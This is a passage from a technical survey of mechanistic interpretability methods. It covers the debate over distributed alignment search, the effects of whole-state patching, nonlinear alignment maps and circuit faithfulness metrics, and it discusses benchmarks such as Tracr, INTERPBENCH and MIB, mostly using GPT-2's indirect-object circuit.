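The two-coordinate example can also be described using (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as the axes. Both coordinates then track the concept and affect the output, but their effects cancel. Neither choice of axes is mathematically preferable. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but think a real network is unlikely to contain pairs of meaningful features that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports their view, since a random layer has learned no features that could cancel.

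Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got similar figures, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the neurons. They also point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answers. In GPT-2 it averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and halving it still leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

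But a low IIA doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so patching one of them rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this. When they trained DAS on single attention heads in layer 8, every head had an IIA of 0%, including the two that earlier work had identified as carrying the position of the repeated name. Even together, those two heads had an IIA below 20%.

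Wu and colleagues also question the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. They apply it to a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. Only the third entry carries x to the output, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a faithful direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. After they remove its disconnected part, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. By the same calculation, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect, so the test scores it above the faithful direction.

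However, Makelov and colleagues rescale what remains of a direction, after removing its disconnected part, to length one before they patch. Wu and colleagues expect this to strengthen their objection, but it weakens it, because both directions keep their full effect after rescaling. The small network is poorly suited to the test because its output depends on a single direction, so removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves only that one. GPT-2's layer 8 passes on 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

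Their objection to another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also found that patching a direction in a layer of a larger GPT-2 could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", although patching all of the layer's neurons had almost no effect. They linked such patches to small edits of the layer's weights, which could explain why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction only had to produce the source's answer and may not work for any other fact.

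The two groups broadly agree on the measurements for the indirect-object task. They disagree about what to call a direction that can steer the model when activations in a normal run don't vary along the part of the direction that does the steering. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure, meaning something the network could do. A claim about the steps of the model's algorithm needs evidence about what the network does without the patch, and it hardly uses the layer-8 neurons on this task.

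### Why a part can do more than the whole

Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, at 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. The output here is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, patching along d changes the output by

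e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The sum of this effect over a complete set of perpendicular directions is w · Δ, the first-order effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions together change the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example the formula is exact, and the two effects, 1 and −1, add up to 0.

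A direction with a larger effect doesn't necessarily match the concept better. Suppose that Δ = (1, 0), along the concept, and w = (1, 1). The concept's own direction has an effect of 1, the same as the whole state. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to this halfway direction has an effect of −0.207. A method that rewards larger effects will therefore favour the halfway direction over the concept's own.

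DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which rewards larger effects because it keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the entire output of the last layer at the last position. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so this patch has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this effect T.

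A search found a direction with an effect reliably above T in 1,124 combinations of model and task. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of them, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across the models. Training from the same initial directions with a squared error that penalised any departure from T gave effects that differed from T by a median of 3.0%, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

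How far a direction can exceed T depends on the network. When all pairs contrast the same two answers, the largest possible effect is approximately

T/2 × (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that determines the output. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 T. The angle can be computed before any training, and it predicted the largest effect to within a median of 2–6%, depending on the model.

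Earlier in the network, a single position carries only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at the same place. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small models. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge a movie from the text "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the judgement by 0.09 T, whereas patching the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. The DAS effect fell to 0.09 T when they held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, so the learned patch had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended. Across all places, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over whole-state patching but kept 90% of the effect of whole-state patching.

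Another possible explanation is that the source differs from the base in a second feature, which pushes the output the other way and makes the whole-state effect too small. In one set of sentence pairs for testing subject-verb agreement, for instance, the noun changes as well as its number, as in "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed. The median effect of DAS at the last layer was still between 1.20 T and 2.14 T, about the same as before. The new pairs rule out the change of noun as the explanation, but not a feature that always accompanies the plural.

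### Whole-state patching as a reference

Whole-state patching learns nothing, so no training objective can inflate its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting it next to every learned effect, in three steps:

1. Patch the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Use whichever gives this place the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, don't count the excess as stronger evidence that the place carries the concept.
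3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses this place.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen. The third step applied to 4,300 of the 18,221 places, where the median learned effect was only 0.04 T. It would also have caught the direction in GPT-2's layer-8 neurons, where patching the whole layer had the opposite effect.

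The comparison concerns the size of an effect and can mislead about the direction itself. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the reference, yet other evidence supports it. In the network with the hidden state (x, 0, x), the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison does not reveal the illusion. The input pairs also have to be well matched, because a whole-state patch copies everything that differs between two inputs and is a poor reference if some other property is supposed to stay the same. Such a patch can also miss an effect that the network spreads over three or more parts of a sentence.

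IIA can fail to reveal an inflated effect because it measures only the share of correct answers, which can't rise further once whole-state patching gets them all right. At the last layer, the median IIA was 0.93–0.97 for whole-state patching and 0.96–1.00 for DAS, depending on the model. The two methods differed much less in IIA than in the size of their effects. Benchmarks that rank methods by effect size have the opposite problem, because they favour methods trained to produce large effects.

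### Nonlinear maps

DAS rotates the activation and then swaps some of its coordinates, so it can find only variables that occupy a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function φ in place of the rotation. The experimenter computes φ(h_b) and φ(h_s), copies the entries that stand for a variable from the second to the first, and applies the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call φ an alignment map. They prove that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

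1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. From every layer, each possible answer can be reached by some choice of activations.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one free in every layer.
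5. The network solves the task.

In the proof, φ itself can carry out the algorithm. The second assumption ensures that the activations identify the input, so φ can look up the value of each variable and store it in a separate entry. When a swap changes one of these values, the algorithm's answer may change. The third assumption guarantees that some activation produces the new answer, and the inverse of φ can be built to return that activation. The proof covers only swaps that use values some input would produce, which are the ones experimenters normally make.

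A perfect IIA then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, since a rival algorithm for the same task could score just as well. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about perfect probes also depends on the second assumption, and their argument applies to interventions too if the map that defines them can be arbitrarily complex.

The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In one task, a network with three small hidden layers received two pairs of items. It had to distinguish cases where the items were equal in both pairs or in neither from cases where they were equal in only one. With linear maps, IIA for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer stored them separately there. With nonlinear maps, IIA was almost perfect in all three layers, so this apparent evidence about where the equalities were stored disappeared.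 The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% even when the network was untrained.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their nonlinear map was a neural network trained on a million interventions. It reached nearly perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage they tested. The map must therefore have supplied much of the computation itself. Untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee these results.

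The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Such a map could therefore be a case of extreme overfitting. Sutter and colleagues report, however, that the maps they learned did generalise to unseen test data, and they leave the reason open.

In this task, however, testing on new names revealed a false alignment that testing on new sentences alone had not. The test sentences in the main experiment were new, but the names in them could also appear in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly well.

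### Should the maps be linear?

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, their IIA roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But using only linear maps assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. Some recurrent networks appear to store sequences nonlinearly, and DAS would miss variables stored that way. A method that assumes linear encoding also can't easily test whether the encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to the earlier, unsettled dispute over how complex a probe may be. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

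Linear maps can still produce effects that the network doesn't. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task. Linear patches along a single direction produced the effect in GPT-2's layer-8 neurons and nearly all of the excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. Restricting the map limits how much of the algorithm it can compute, but a patch can still activate a path that the network doesn't normally use. A linear alignment is more convincing if it also works on new names or other new content, fails on an untrained network, and has an effect no larger than that of patching the whole state at the same place.

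## When does a circuit account for a model's behaviour?

A circuit is a claim about a whole network, whereas a patch tests only one place in it. The claim is that some components and connections carry out a behaviour and the rest contribute little. The best-known example is the circuit that the smallest GPT-2 uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the answer "Mary" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

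### The indirect-object circuit

Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A person could solve it by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues found seven classes of attention heads that together do roughly the same thing.

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | Effect |
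|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | copy information about "John" to "went" |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | send the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
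| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | varies | take over if the name movers are ablated |

They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. The patched values came from a prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names, so it had no right answer. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on towards the input. They also tested the heads' roles separately by passing the internal state at a name through a name mover. That name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average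 head.

An induction head usually raises the logit of the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, here "went", but in this circuit later heads unexpectedly use its output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from prompts where the first occurrence was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from prompts with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Researchers can therefore identify an induction head from its attention pattern without knowing what later components do with its output.

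If GPT-2 relies on detecting repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

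### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over prompts containing three unrelated names. They left the feed-forward layers intact. The circuit therefore explains only the attention heads' contribution, and GPT-2 can't do the task without the feed-forward layers that come after the first one.

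Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the normalised score as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The circuit's score is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where m is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 and 3.10 for the circuit. They took 0 as the baseline, m(∅), which gives 3.10/3.56, or 87%. The score depends on this baseline. If the ablated values came from a prompt with the two names swapped, m(∅) would be about −3.56, and a circuit that reached 3.10 would score 6.66/7.12, or 94%.

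A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism, like the circuit with only unit A in the earlier two-unit network. The omission shows up when an experimenter removes A from both, because the circuit then has nothing left while the network still works through B. Completeness extends this test to every set K of components in the circuit. If F is the average logit difference, then

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

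should always be small. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, almost the size of the circuit's entire logit difference. The sets they found this way mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious interpretation.

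Minimality requires every component v to contribute something. Removing a single name mover may do little while others can replace it, so the test first removes a suitable set K and then measures

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K.

Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a smaller one that lacked the backup and negative name movers, among other heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, which made it more faithful than the full circuit. But it did much worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, so faithfulness alone is a poor guide to which heads belong in a circuit.

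### How the test affects the score

The figure of 87% also depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways:

- Wang and colleagues had described the circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores.
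- Taking the ablated values from a single three-name prompt instead of an average gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ignoring the token positions at which the circuit's heads are supposed to act lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more three-name prompts raised them.
- Prompts that begin with "John and Mary" scored higher than prompts that begin with "Mary and John".

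The median score was well over 100% when connections were ablated and token positions respected, the setup that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does, so the parts left out must normally reduce that advantage. Ablating connections doesn't always raise the score. On a copying task, Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of each chosen component instead of only the chosen connections.

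When a circuit is scored by dividing its logit difference by the model's, the result depends on whether the averaging over prompts happens before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%, whereas scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when each prompt was scored first.

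Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with their average over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a best circuit requires specifying the ablation and the score as well as the set of prompts.

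When the circuit was scored on each prompt separately, the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit seemed to match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces the extreme values to the formula for the normalised score, which divides by the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. When the two outputs are nearly the same, the denominator is close to zero and a small error becomes a huge percentage. In one subject-verb example, the score was off by 0.27 with 31 connections in the circuit but by about 80 with a larger circuit. Finding a separate circuit for each prompt did not remove the problem. Prompts with smaller denominators tended to have worse normalised scores,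 even though the absolute gap between circuit and model was smaller.

This is good evidence that the most extreme scores are harmless. It probably explains less of the spread among ordinary prompts, where GPT-2 clearly prefers one name. Wu and colleagues also tested circuits found by their own automatic search, not the one Wang and colleagues assembled by hand.

### Hypothesis tests

A score of 87% is hard to judge without a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of an ideal circuit into three strict statistical tests and applied them to two circuits planted in small transformers and four discovered in trained ones. The discovered circuits were for identifying indirect objects, continuing repeated sequences (the induction circuit), choosing a year later than one in the prompt ("greater-than"), and completing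 variable names in a Python docstring.

| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | outperform the model on about half of the examples and do worse on the other half | none |
| Independence | leave the rest of the model with scores unrelated to the full model's once the circuit is knocked out | induction |
| Minimality | contain no connection that matters as little as an irrelevant one | induction, docstring |

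To measure the effect of removing an irrelevant connection, Shi and colleagues added random paths to a circuit, removed one of the added connections each time, and recorded the change. They then looked for connections in the original circuit whose removal had no larger effect. The planted circuits met the ideals. The induction and docstring circuits come from small models. Neither of the two GPT-2 circuits passed any of the strict tests.

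About 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributes, because a head can contribute even if some of its connections don't, and because they had looked for a set K that would show each head's contribution.

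More lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its score is not due to chance. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out this circuit alone when the ablated values came from altered prompts. Setting the values to zero removed this anomaly. Knockout damage is therefore unreliable as the only measure of a circuit's quality.

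Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real departure, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Automatic methods score every connection, average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections that score highest. Patching connections one at a time is slow, so the most popular methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one.

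Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of GPT-2's connections for individual prompts. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean, but with the basic gradient method it often exceeded the mean. They also repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets, drawing prompts with replacement so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

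Across three models and three tasks, including indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 at that level of overlap. The index was 0.799 when the prompts were paraphrased and 0.790 with new datasets from the same generator. GPT-2's circuits were more stable than those of Llama-3.2-1B, a more recent model from Meta. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings.

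Changing the search settings could produce an almost entirely different circuit. For indirect objects in the instruction-tuned Llama, one variant's circuit had an overlap index of only 0.071 with a median circuit. The circuits compared had only 3 to 12 connections and gave different answers from the model on 69–82% of prompts. Their differences show that the search is unreliable for circuits this small, but they aren't evidence that the model contains several good circuits.

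Some of the instability comes from the way the methods estimate effects. The popular method EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Let aₖ be an activation after k of K steps, and gₖ the gradient of the output with respect to it. EAP-IG computes

score = (a_K − a₀) × average of gₖ

while Wu and colleagues use a quantity called conductance:

score = Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

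Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the gradient is 0 in the first step and 2 in the second. EAP-IG gives the connection a score of 1. Conductance gives it 0, because the output was insensitive to the activation during the step in which the activation changed. Across four models and three tasks, conductance circuits found from different samples overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, or more, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

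### Do different circuits do different things?

Circuits still differed between phrasings even with better estimates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2, and the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

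But Makou and colleagues' comparison of rare and common words suggested that different circuits can do the same job. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for the same word-frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits for different ranges, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. In the largest model, even repeated searches within one range gave an index of only 0.385.

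The connections found for only one word-frequency range recovered none of the task performance by themselves. When added to the connections common to all ranges, they helped on other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own range. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Their tests found two mechanisms in these models, so the negative result on word frequency isn't simply due to the tests being unable to detect a difference. The tests could still have missed specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

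A circuit found on one form of a task often fails to transfer to another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks. Some variants had three people instead of two, some used the passive voice, and some replaced names with single letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Among 136 pairs of variants in three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For the indirect-object task, both transferred in 3 pairs, only one did in 14, and neither did in 4.

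In one task, a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on them but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

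The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is more ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other. Rai and colleagues counted a drop as a failure only if it was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test prompts. This margin doesn't cover variation from the circuit search itself, so some failures may be due to an unstable search.

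A high-scoring circuit can also be a mixture of circuits for different tasks. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half questions about boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found for one task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. The single circuit was largely a merger of these two, sharing 15% of its connections with only the arithmetic circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

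The proposed remedy is to group prompts by which connections matter for each, then search for a circuit within each group. This grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits did not consistently differ from one another more than circuits from random groups did.

### Many explanations with a perfect fit

More data or a better estimator may reduce instability, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively to find out how common non-identifiability is.

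One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate with a threshold of 0.25 and an AND gate with a threshold of 0.75. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

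Several explanations can also fit when researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

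As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a perfect score on it is a weak requirement, but many circuits can also score perfectly on a richer task. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs that both solve the indirect-object task with perfect accuracy and share only 4.1% of their connections. The two subgraphs may still carry out the same computation.

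Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. Causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search, is stricter. It requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify every omission by showing that the omitted part has no causal role. In the two-unit network, this rules out the circuit with only unit A. Another option is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, including whether it stays the same under changes that should not affect it.

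Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, but anyone claiming that GPT-2 takes particular steps to reach "Mary" needs reasons to prefer that account over its rivals. Stricter requirements can rule out every candidate without supplying a better one. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit and its smaller rival both failed the hardest completeness test by similarly large margins.

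## Do the methods recover a mechanism known in advance?

Disputes about the circuits in GPT-2 are hard to settle because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a transformer that implements an algorithm they chose, running a method on it, and comparing the result with that algorithm. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 connections belong to the known circuit, and a search returns 12 connections, 9 of them correct. The search has found 90% of the circuit and wrongly included 3 of the other 90 connections. Most searches give every connection a score, so researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), with the circuit's connections as the positive examples.

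### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations treat each position separately, like a feed-forward part. Others choose which positions to look at and average a value over them, like an attention head. The main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

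1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program, with a node for each operation.
2. List the values each operation can return. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
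3. Translate each node separately, into a feed-forward block or an attention head.
4. Assign these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Reserve separate directions in the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the compiled example, the residual stream has 14 entries. Twelve hold the token, its position and some constants, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. For the input "x a c x", after a marker for the start of the text, the model computes:

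| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the first feed-forward part | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention part | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first attention part and the second feed-forward part do nothing, and are there only because the architecture alternates attention and feed-forward parts. A circuit search should therefore leave both out. A probe can also mislead about where a step happens. The input vector already has an entry for "x", so a linear probe can recognise an "x" before the model has computed `is_x`.

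### Training a network to contain a circuit

Compiled models are very different from trained ones. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that no two of its features share dimensions. A method could do well on such a model by exploiting these properties.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by learning a linear map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model in the example needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. But a compressed model for sorting numbers, though almost perfectly accurate, no longer matched the original layer by layer. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model had a separate entry for every possible position. The compiler's description therefore no longer exactly described how the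 compressed model worked.

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to carry out the known algorithm. They start from interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher first decides which component of the network should stand for each variable V of the algorithm. During training, she repeatedly takes a base input b and a source input s, gives V its value from s, and patches the matching component in the same way. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

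alignment loss = Σ Loss(algorithm on b with V from s, network on b with V's component from s)

The weakness is that training never patches the components that match nothing in the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2 and the network adds up three components, of which only the first should matter. The first computes 3x + 2, the second x and the third −x. Patching the first from an input of 4 into an input of 1 changes the output from 5 to 14, exactly as the algorithm predicts. But patching the second changes the output from 5 to 8, so a component outside the supposed circuit affects the answer. The strict version of the training adds a second penalty:

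strictness loss = Σ Loss(correct answer for b, network on b with an unmatched component from s)

A third term rewards correct answers without any patching. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until both kinds of patch gave the required output on every validation example. Components outside the circuit often changed the output in models trained without the strictness loss, but had little effect in the strict models.

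This held when Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their averages, but not when they set the components to zero (zero ablation). The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which is lost when the component is set to zero. Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

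INTERPBENCH contains 86 such models, of which 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than the compiled model's weights are. The strict models also responded more like ordinarily trained ones when the parts that a circuit search had rejected were removed. They are still tiny, with at most four heads per layer in the RASP models, and each performs only one task.

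Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those with little effect, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found the two about equally good. EAP, the basic gradient method, did poorly, but EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC.

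EAP may have done poorly partly because of the models it was tested on. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. EAP relies on gradients, so it could fail on these models and still work on an ordinary one. But EAP-IG also uses gradients, and it did well.

### MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that mostly uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding a single variable of an algorithm. The tracks share four tasks, which cover indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions.

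The circuit track measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and computes two scores from the resulting curve. CPR is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that match the model closely. If faithfulness were 1.4 at every size, CPR would be 1.4, an excellent score, but CMD would be 0.4, where 0 is ideal.

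Neither score requires knowing the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a model with a planted indirect-object circuit, trained the same way as the INTERPBENCH models, and measured AUROC on it. The table compares those results with CMD on the same task in two ordinary models.

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD |
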